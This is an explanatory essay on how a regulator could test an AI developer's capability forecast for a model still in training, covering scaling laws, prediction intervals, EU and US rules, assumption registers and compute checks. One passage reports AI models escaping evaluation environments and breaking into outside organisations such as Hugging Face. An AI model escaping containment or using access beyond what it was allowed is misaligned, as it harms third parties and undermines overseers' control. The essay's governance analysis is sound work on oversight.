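# How a regulator can test a developer's capability forecast for an AI model still in training

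## How a model is trained and what can be predicted about it

A capability forecast is a developer's dated statement of how well an unfinished AI model will perform on named tests, including the uncertainty in that estimate. Developers make these forecasts because a large training run is slow and expensive, and they want some idea of the result before paying for it. A regulator could use the same forecast to decide whether a run should go ahead, and on what conditions, before a potentially dangerous model exists. To do this, the regulator must be able to test the forecast. How far it can do so depends on how developers build models and which parts of the process are regular enough to predict.

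### From design to release

Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts. In *K2-Horizon*, however, the K2 Team (2026), a university group, released the data, the logs and 380 intermediate versions of six language models. These records make the largest of the six a convenient example.

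Before training, the developer chooses the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training gradually adjusts. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 376 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion on any one piece of text, because its design sends each piece to only a few specialised blocks. The developer also chooses how much text to train the model on, counted in tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The main training of the largest K2-Horizon model used 15.1 trillion tokens. Token counts from different developers are not directly comparable, because models can divide the same text differently. Even within the K2-Horizon family, the smallest model has a vocabulary about a quarter the size of the others', so it splits the same text into more tokens.

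Parameters and tokens together largely determine the amount of computing, or compute, used in training. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. FLOP measures total computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the two to the distance a car has travelled and its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, about 53,000 such chips would need a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

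Before committing that much hardware, the developer runs small trials. These often form a model ladder, a series of small models trained by one recipe at increasing sizes. The developer looks for a pattern that should hold for the big run. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates error or test scores to size, data or compute. Suppose three trial models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, have errors of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.43. Each step cuts the error by a tenth, so the law predicts about 2.19 for the next. Such patterns also guide engineering choices. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the parameters, fell roughly with the square root of model size, and set the large model's rate accordingly.

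Small trials can also mislead. When the same team halved the amount of text per adjustment in three trial models, error on the training text fell by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back from training, error fell by only 1.1% in one model and 0.4% in another, and rose slightly in the third. The team adopted the smaller amount anyway, which may well have been sensible, but a reviewer who saw only the training figures would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

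Pre-training, the long and costly part, comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters. The usual measure of error is the loss, which for a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. Developers track the average loss over a great many tokens daily. Late in the first phase of its pre-training, the large K2-Horizon model had a loss of 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% on the correct token.

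A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what data produced it. After 210,000 steps (each step is one round of adjustment, here on about 34 million tokens), the developers changed the mixture of text. Loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps and was still 0.98 after another 240,000 steps, higher than just before the change. This doesn't show that the model got worse, because the two mixtures produce different losses.

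During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. Checkpoints let the developer return to an earlier point if training goes wrong. Late in the first phase, the loss rose twentyfold, from roughly 0.9 to 18, and restarting from the latest checkpoint repeatedly led to the same problem until the engineers went back several thousand steps. Over the whole of pre-training, the team rewound the large model past its latest checkpoint 40 times. Checkpoints are also useful to a regulator because someone can test them before training ends.

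Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which uses more carefully chosen material and longer documents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this stage on one of Nvidia's models. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking them) in which the model must repair faults in real software. Given identical training afterwards, the model solved 60.7% of the tasks without mid-training and 64.5% with it.

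Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. The developer trains it on worked demonstrations, or uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. For the large K2-Horizon model this took 13.3 days. The team trained five separate versions, including one for searching, one for using tools and one for scientific reasoning, and merged them into one. They then looked for what the merged model still did badly and trained it again on that. This last step is hard to specify in advance because it depends on which weaknesses the developer finds.

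A developer's staff usually get to use a model before customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. At this stage the system already does real work, such as writing the company's code. The developer may later release it to customers or the public.

### The chain from compute to dangerous ability

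A capability forecast is a chain of three inferences. The developer predicts the loss from the planned compute, predicts test scores from the loss, and then treats the scores as a sign of how capable the model will be at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Each inference is less reliable than the one before, because training lowers the loss directly, while a test score depends on particular skills that the loss averages together with everything else. The last inference is the weakest because a safe test can only imitate the dangerous task.

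Good evidence supports the first link. The K2 Team trained four models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens, and divided each model's loss by its own final value. The four curves nearly coincided. Dividing by the final value forces them to meet at the end, so only their agreement over the rest of the run counts as evidence. The result holds for models built by one team with settings scaled together, and a developer who changes the recipe between the trials and the main run can rely on it less.

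Evidence on the second link is mixed. Two of those four models had quite different designs, one using about a seventh as many parameters per token as the other, but their losses stayed close throughout. Their scores on four common benchmarks were also close, as one would hope, with gaps of 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that scores then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for an almost-right answer. They may be right, but the all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters to a regulator, because attack software that almost works does no damage.

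Post-training weakens this link further. Singhal and colleagues found that measurements taken before post-training did not reliably predict a model's results afterwards, so they gave each candidate a short, fixed course of further training and then tested it. A forecast that predicts a finished product's scores directly from pre-training loss does not account for this problem.

On the third link, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and performance in real use. Tests often overstate what a model can do. A model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software, and if the questions had leaked into its training data, the score partly measures memory. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, which a safety regulator has more reason to fear. Results depend on the prompt and on the examples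 chosen, so a low score is weak evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. Heim and Koessler reach a similar ranking starting from compute, which they call a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

Forecasting is still useful despite these limits, but a single number is not enough. A usable forecast includes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. A developer might predict a score of 60%, with a 90% interval from 50% to 70%. If the developer's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten outcomes will fall inside them, so a run of misses is much stronger evidence of poor calibration than a single miss. The reviewer compares the range with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stricter rules or a refusal apply. For example, the threshold might be the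 ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Someone then has to decide which test score corresponds to that ability, and that decision is subject to all the doubts about the third link.

### Why review before the model exists

Testing a finished model is more accurate than forecasting its capabilities, and a forecast cannot replace that testing. But if a regulator skips the forecast and waits for the finished model, problems can arise before testing begins.

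Some harm happens during the tests themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including an unreleased one, had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had got into three outside organisations during evaluations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic said its staff and a contractor had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment had internet access. A forecast would not have corrected that misunderstanding. But the people who build a test environment need to know before the first test how strong a model it has to hold, and a forecast could give them that information.

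The next exposure comes when the company uses the model internally. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, trained to comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders can't see this use, so a regulator gets none of the signals that a released product generates, such as complaints, press coverage and independent research. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had already argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that governance of internal deployment seemed to be absent.

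OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and how the company paused access. The case supports early review, since the failures came before any release. It also shows a problem for forecasters, because even a perfect prediction of the scores on those tests would not have exposed the failures.

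Someone can steal a dangerous model before it is deployed, by copying the file of its parameters, known as the weights, once training has produced it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes this argument and cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent. The final weights of the large K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. The strength of the argument depends on the developer's security, but the exposure begins before training ends, since a thief could take a late checkpoint and finish the training elsewhere.

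The last reason is money. A leading run costs about $500 million in computing alone, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. A regulator that objects to a plan can ask for a smaller run or different data, but one that objects to a finished model is asking its owner to write off the whole sum, and would need very strong evidence and resolve to maintain its objection. Early notice is also useful when the regulator has no objection. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, points out that outside testers can prepare better if they know when training will end.

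Companies might object to the burden, but Belfield replies that they already hold most of the information. The K2 Team's work supports this in one respect, since they chose their mixture of training text by predicting the benchmark scores it would give at full scale. Producing a forecast is ordinary engineering for such a team, though defending it to a sceptical outsider is extra work.

### Forecasts before the run and during it

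A forecast made before a training run begins is based entirely on other models: the trial runs, the developer's earlier products and whatever competitors have published. The forecast is most uncertain at this stage, but the regulator also has the most freedom to act, because almost everything about the plan can still be changed easily.

A forecast updated during the run can draw on the model itself, because the reviewer can compare the actual loss with the predicted loss and test checkpoints directly. Belfield asks developers to explain in advance how they will monitor a run, on the grounds that scaling laws are not an exact science and surprises happen. By the time a reviewer can make these checks, the developer has already spent some of the money. When the K2-Horizon developers changed their text mixture, the large model had seen 47% of its pre-training tokens.

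That change also shows why an update needs careful reading. Anyone who had predicted the loss on the original mixture would have seen the curve jump and might have declared the forecast wrong, although the developers had replaced the mixture it was based on. A checkpoint can also lead a regulator to underestimate the finished model. In the first stage of mid-training, the large model's loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65 as the developers lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, and all of its post-training was still to come. So an update has to be dated and list what has changed in the plan, and the developer has to keep the original forecast on file unaltered. Otherwise a developer could revise its forecast slightly every week and appear to have predicted the final result perfectly.

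## What the law asks for and what a testable forecast contains

As of December 2026, none of the EU's AI Act, US federal policy, or the frontier AI laws of California and New York requires developers to get approval before training a model. Developers do have to hand over documents, some of which contain parts of a capability forecast. The European rules come closest to requiring a complete forecast.

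### What regulators can demand now

Article 52 of the AI Act obliges a developer to notify the European Commission when a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Notification doesn't stop the training run. The detailed duties are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter offers developers one way to comply with the Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who don't sign the Code may show compliance by other means, and the Commission's powers to request information, access models and recall them start on 2 August 2026.

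Developers that sign write a framework, a standing document on how they manage severe risks. For most risks, the framework defines tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Measure 1.1(2)(c) then requires each developer to estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on joint forecasts with other developers. The developer must also state the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties.

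This is a real forecast, but it only gives a date by which some model will cross a threshold, and a reviewer would ask about a particular training run. A developer could write "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028", train three models in that time, and never state what it expected of any of them. The date could also turn out right by coincidence, if the method underestimated progress but chips were delivered late. The Commission's AI Office may also receive the estimate late, because the developer has four weeks after notifying the Commission to confirm its framework (and must do so at least two weeks before release), then five business days to give the office an unredacted copy.

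Measure 1.2 of the Code applies during training. The developer runs quick evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can set these by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. It can leave the full risk assessment until shortly before release. Under Measure 4.2, developers also commit to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin. Of all these rules, this comes closest to one that could stop training, but the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

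California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a system in which companies devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. Similar frameworks have followed in Illinois and in New York, with its RAISE Act. These frameworks can produce useful evidence about finished models, but they help less before training, because a company that has made no numerical prediction has given the state nothing to check.

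The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary federal review. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for developing or releasing a model.

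The framework's final form is secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met their August deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that it was still unpublished. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A meeting with companies did reveal that the review leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the framework involves forecasts. The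 order mentions only a benchmark, which needs a model to run on.

"Voluntary" may understate the government's power, at least over models that already exist. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that an export-control directive in June forced Anthropic to take two of its best models offline. Gao also cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model endangers national security.

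### Proposals that would make training wait

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. Firms test more thoroughly when the regulator can refuse approval, and a firm planning more products has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

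Medicines are the standard example of approval regulation, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI fits the pattern. A drug is a definite molecule, and its regulators know most of the ways it can go wrong and have statistics for measuring them. It is much harder to say where one AI model ends and another begins, or to list the harms a model might do. The comparison is weaker still when approval comes before training. A drug company submits trials of the molecule it wants to sell, but an AI developer at this stage can offer only a forecast, based on results from other models and an argument for extrapolating from them.

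*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. A separate licence would cover data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A data centre running at exactly that speed would need about three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule would cover any single site that could reach it in months. The regulator could also ban certain abilities, including escaping from a test environment and improving other AI systems.

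The proposal doesn't mention capability forecasts, but officials would need them to enforce its bans. An official who licenses a training run before it starts has to judge whether the model is likely to develop a prohibited ability, and only a forecast can inform that judgement.

Under *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted on an online forum, each company registers before training how it expects the model to behave and what would make it halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and the registered runs can begin. The regulator evaluates all the models it receives by 30 June as a group. On 31 December, it approves for sale those that behaved as expected and passed the safety tests. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator delays the next increase.

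Under this plan a company could lose a product over a bad forecast, which gives it a strong reason to understand what it is building but also a reason to be vague. A registered prediction of "between 10% and 90%" can hardly fail, so the regulator would have to reward predictions for being narrow as well as correct. The plan's author also admits that post-training and extra computing at the time of use could make a model more capable than the version the regulator evaluated, and that the plan does not directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training. The plan also assumes that tests designed around one generation of models will work for the next. That assumption is reasonable if progress is smooth, but it would fail if ability jumped suddenly, which is what a safety regulator most needs to catch.

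### Should the rules attach to companies instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think regulation should apply to companies rather than models, for instance to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Part of their case is that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading ones at mathematics and coding because it had learned to reason at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that legislators had been considering. Compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data or a training run that failed and had to be restarted. "Model" is hard to define too, since developers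 constantly adjust, combine and extend the models they have, and a law that attaches a duty to each new model has to define what counts as new. Some dangers also arise outside the model, such as a saboteur on the staff or a rival government that steals a training method.

They also warn that rules that take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability would give developers a reason not to look for one.

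Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to select models for closer examination. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler, writing a few months before o1 appeared, judged training compute the most suitable measure for this because regulators can quantify it and it correlates with capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that thresholds limit the burden of regulation, which they should do if developers below the threshold are exempt. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute a project uses, with itemised accounts and reasonable estimates, because leaving out discarded work would create loopholes.

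This reply addresses the counting problem in outline, but a filter based on compute will still miss a small model with an unexpectedly good training method. A spending threshold would be better at catching such a model, provided a big company is developing it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a large developer might have to disclose, between its regular reports, any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. A training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is surely such a decision, and the company can't know whether the gain is likely to be substantial without making a forecast. Rules based on companies and rules based on training runs can therefore work together, with annual spending determining which companies must file and each large run determining when. A company would have to file whatever it expected to find, which removes the incentive to avoid forecasting.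 Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to mixed designs like this, and they accept that company-based rules would face many of the same issues. Their point about saboteurs and stolen methods still holds, since a capability forecast doesn't address either and a regulator needs other rules for them.

### A hypothetical filing

Suppose a developer applies for permission to train a model with ten times as much compute as its last one. The test measures one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

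| Item in the filing | Value |
|---|---|
| Previous model: training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Previous model: score on the test | 20% |
| Planned model: training compute | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Planned model: parameters | 2 × 10¹² |
| Planned model: training tokens | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
| Planned model: forecast score | 40% |
| Planned model: 90% prediction interval | 32% to 48% |
| Capability threshold | 60% |

The decision depends on whether the developer's interval is reliable. The top of the interval is 12 points below the 60% threshold. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, the interval implies a chance of about 1 in 50,000 that the model will score 60% or more. If the true uncertainty is twice as wide as the developer thinks, that chance rises to about 1 in 50, even though the central forecast is the same. A testable filing therefore includes what the reviewer needs to check whether the interval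 is reliable.

### What makes the forecast testable

The filing first has to name the exact test, including its version and the number of tasks. The number matters because chance affects the score more when there are fewer tasks. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, drawn at random from a much larger pool, and the finished model can do exactly 40% of the pool. By chance alone, its score would fall outside the range from 32% to 48% about one time in ten. The developer's interval would then cover only the chance in which tasks were drawn, with no room for errors in the forecasting method. With 1,000 tasks, chance accounts for only about 2.5 points either way, which leaves the rest of the interval for forecasting errors.

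A testable forecast also has to specify the scoring before anyone sees a result, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of half-finished answers. If a model has a 40% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent, it will solve about 78% of the tasks when it gets three tries at each. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual gain would be smaller. Still, a developer who files "40%" without stating the number of tries leaves unclear whether the model is below the threshold or well above it.

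A probability distribution is better than an interval. A 90% interval doesn't show how the remaining 10% of the probability is distributed, and the reviewer cares most about outcomes above the 60% threshold. Two developers could file the same range, 32% to 48%, even if one put the chance of reaching the threshold at 1 in 50,000 and the other at 1 in 100. The filing should at least state the probability of reaching the threshold.

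A testable forecast also includes its evidence, meaning both the data from the model ladder and the curve the developer fitted to them. For each small model, the reviewer needs the size, the amount of training text, the compute, the loss, the test score, the date and the recipe. The list has to include runs that failed or that the developer left out of the fit, because a developer who can choose the points can make the curve look better. The reviewer can also use the data to calculate the extrapolation distance, which is the planned run's compute divided by that of the largest run in the fit. If the hypothetical developer's fit includes its previous model, the distance is 10. If the fit stops at trial models of 10²⁴ FLOP, the distance is 1,000, and the same 40% forecast deserves much less trust.

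Belfield suggests a further check that needs no access to the ladder. A developer can state the dates of the run, the planned compute, the amount of data and the expected capability, which scaling laws imply should be in proportion. If they aren't, the reviewer can ask the developer why. Companies may regard such figures as commercial secrets, because rivals could use them to work out costs and release dates. Belfield accepts that some details should go only to trusted bodies such as the home government. This limits the public's ability to check the forecast, but not the reviewer's.

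### The assumption register

Even good data support a forecast only if certain things are true that the data can't show. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to list these assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. Judging by developers' safety plans, they write, the standard way to guard against dangers from future models is to test for precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. They identify seven assumptions on which that practice rests:

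1. The developer has considered all the ways in which the next models could cause serious harm.
2. The tests are a good measure of the precursors.
3. The dangerous ability can't develop without the precursors.
4. The testers bring out the precursor abilities that a model really has.
5. The gap in compute between the precursors and the dangerous ability is large enough for testers to notice the warning in time.
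6. The developer tracks everything that raises capability, including design, data quality and training methods as well as compute.
7. The forecasting method turns all this into accurate predictions.

In the hypothetical filing, the previous model's 20% serves as the precursor. The fifth assumption is then that ten times the compute will not take a model from 20% to 60%. The sixth becomes a list of every way the planned model differs from the previous one apart from size.

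Barnett and Thiergart think the sixth assumption may be feasible if developers report honestly, but they are much more pessimistic about the others. They know of no method for predicting the size of the gap in the fifth, or even whether a gap exists, and they note that forecasters had no track record to support the seventh. They would stop development of high-risk systems unless experts judged the assumptions very likely to hold. The hypothetical run would fail that standard today regardless of its numbers, as would every other run of its kind.

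A regulator that wants to approve at least some runs needs a standard with more than two grades. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a basis for one. It recommends that assessors base the evidence they require on how severe an error could be and whether anyone could reverse it, and it accepts that action can be justified without a single proven explanation. It also warns that completing a documentation checklist proves nothing by itself. It recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review, and all three conditions apply to a developer's forecast of its own model's capabilities.

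Each entry in the register should give the evidence for the assumption and estimate how much the forecast would change if the assumption were false. A reviewer can test and dispute an entry such as "We assume the new reinforcement learning stage adds no more than 5 points, based on four smaller models; if it adds 15, our forecast becomes 50%." An entry such as "We assume no major change in training methods" doesn't help a reviewer, because it gives neither the evidence nor the effect on the forecast.

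### When the developer must file again

Plans change during a training run, so the filing should say in advance which changes cancel the forecast. For models on their way to market, the Code already requires the developer's report to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. A filing made before training could list similar conditions with numerical thresholds. The hypothetical developer might agree to file again if planned compute rises by more than a tenth, if it changes the mixture of training text (as the K2 Team did almost halfway through pre-training), if it adds a post-training stage that the filing doesn't describe, or if a checkpoint scores above 40% before training ends.

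With a list like this, the developer and the regulator don't have to settle Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about what counts as a new model. They only have to agree, before the run, on which changes would make the old forecast worthless. It is important to specify those changes in numbers, because a phrase such as "material change" would let the developer judge what is material in the middle of an expensive run, when it has the most reason to decide that no change qualifies.

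## Checking the planned amount of computing

The hypothetical developer's forecast depends on one number, 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. An error in it would make the predicted loss and score wrong too, so the reviewer checks it first. It is also the easiest number in the filing to check, because the reviewer can calculate it both from the model's design and from the machines that will train it.

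### Two calculations

The calculation from the design is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are for multiplying by the parameter and adding the result, and about four are for calculating how to adjust the parameter. With the filing's numbers, 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (8.3 × 10¹³) is about 10²⁷ FLOP, which matches the developer's figure.

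The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation gave.

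Counting the wrong parameters causes a much bigger error. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, as the largest K2-Horizon model does, only those belong in the formula. With 23.6 billion parameters per token and 15.1 trillion tokens, that model's main training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 376 billion would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, wrongly putting the figure above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The filing therefore has to state whether the planned model uses all 2 × 10¹² parameters on every token. If it used only a tenth of them, the training would need 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer would have to explain why it planned to use ten times as much.

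The calculation from the machines is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and expects 40% utilisation. Together the chips would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 145 days.

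Now suppose the contract for the chips runs for 200 days. That would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the reviewer asks what the other 55 days are for. They may be for repairs, which would add no training compute, or for reinforcement learning that the developer left out of its token count, which could add almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The utilisation figure needs checking too, since at 60% the same chips would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 145 days. The regulator can compare it with the utilisation recorded in logs from the developer's previous run. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that quotes the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run could make the total look half as large as it is.

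Erben and colleagues report that the two calculations usually agree within a factor of two, and they would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That threshold is far too loose for testing a forecast, because the hypothetical developer's planned model differs from its previous one by only a factor of ten. They also suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two results, which is closer to the lower one. For 1.0 × 10²⁷ and 1.4 × 10²⁷, it is about 1.17 × 10²⁷. A safety reviewer would do better to use the higher result until the developer explains the gap.

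### What counts as training

Both calculations depend on which work the developer includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers of the most powerful models to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they list exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* allows fewer exceptions.

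| Work | European Commission | *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Count |
| Training models that the developer later merges | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model | May leave out | Count |
| Failed or discarded experiments | May leave out | Count |

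Synthetic data is material that one model generates for another to learn from. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100, since the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

A teacher model is a strong model whose outputs help to train another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of less than $6 million excluded the cost of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. A developer could make a powerful model look small by leaving out its teacher. The paper exempts models and data that others have released for free, but suggests counting anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it and count only the second half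 of the training.

Adding the teacher model's compute to the total isn't quite right for a capability forecast. Erben and colleagues note that it is extremely hard to determine how much a teacher's training improves the student. If the developer fitted its scaling law to models trained without a teacher, the law can't be used to estimate how much the teacher's FLOP contribute. The developer should list the teacher's FLOP separately, and the reviewer should treat the use of a teacher as a change in training method.

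Reinforcement learning used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. A year later Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total budget.

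A developer can also undercount, because the model uses compute to write its attempts before it learns anything from them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes the usual six. Suppose the planned model writes 10¹³ tokens and learns from a quarter of them. The writing takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the learning 3 × 10²⁵. A developer that counted only the tokens the model learned from would miss more than half of the compute.

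Restarts cause the opposite discrepancy, making the total calculated from the machines higher than the one calculated from the tokens. When the K2 Team rewound its large model, the abandoned steps had used chip time but did not shape the final parameters. The reviewer can accept the difference if the logs show each restart, but should not accept "restarts" as a general explanation for unaccounted-for chip time, because that time could have gone to extra training. For merged models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared starting model once and then adding the separate training of each version.

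The developer has to apply the same counting rules to the previous model and the planned one. If the previous model's 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data but the planned model's 10²⁷ doesn't, the real increase is more than tenfold.

Even careful estimates of training compute are approximate. The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer believes the result is accurate within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects the developer to document its assumptions. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to report before training ends. A developer that reports 10²⁷ FLOP in good faith could therefore use up to 1.3 × 10²⁷.

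### Records that already exist

So far the reviewer has relied on the developer's own figures. EU law already requires developers to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can ask for the documents. Comparing these figures will expose a careless false statement, but not a developer that has adjusted them all to agree.

Training logs have the same weakness, because the developer writes them. They are also bulky. Erben and colleagues say that hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Averages are easier to read but also easier to falsify, so a reviewer might ask for the complete logs of a few days chosen at random.

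Cloud companies hold better evidence. They know how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing. But Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain it, and they note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest encouraging developers to request the records themselves as proof of compliance. A regulator that can refuse a training run could make this a condition of approval. Cloud records are less useful when the developer owns the data centre, has close ties to the company that does, or splits its work among several providers.

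An inventory of chips helps with that problem. The reviewer can compile one from suppliers' sales records, company announcements and, for large sites, satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The hypothetical developer has booked 20 million chip-days and needs 14.5 million for the declared training, so its register would have to account for the other 5.5 million. Compute accounting is still only a proposal as a general system, and it can't account for chips missing from the inventory.

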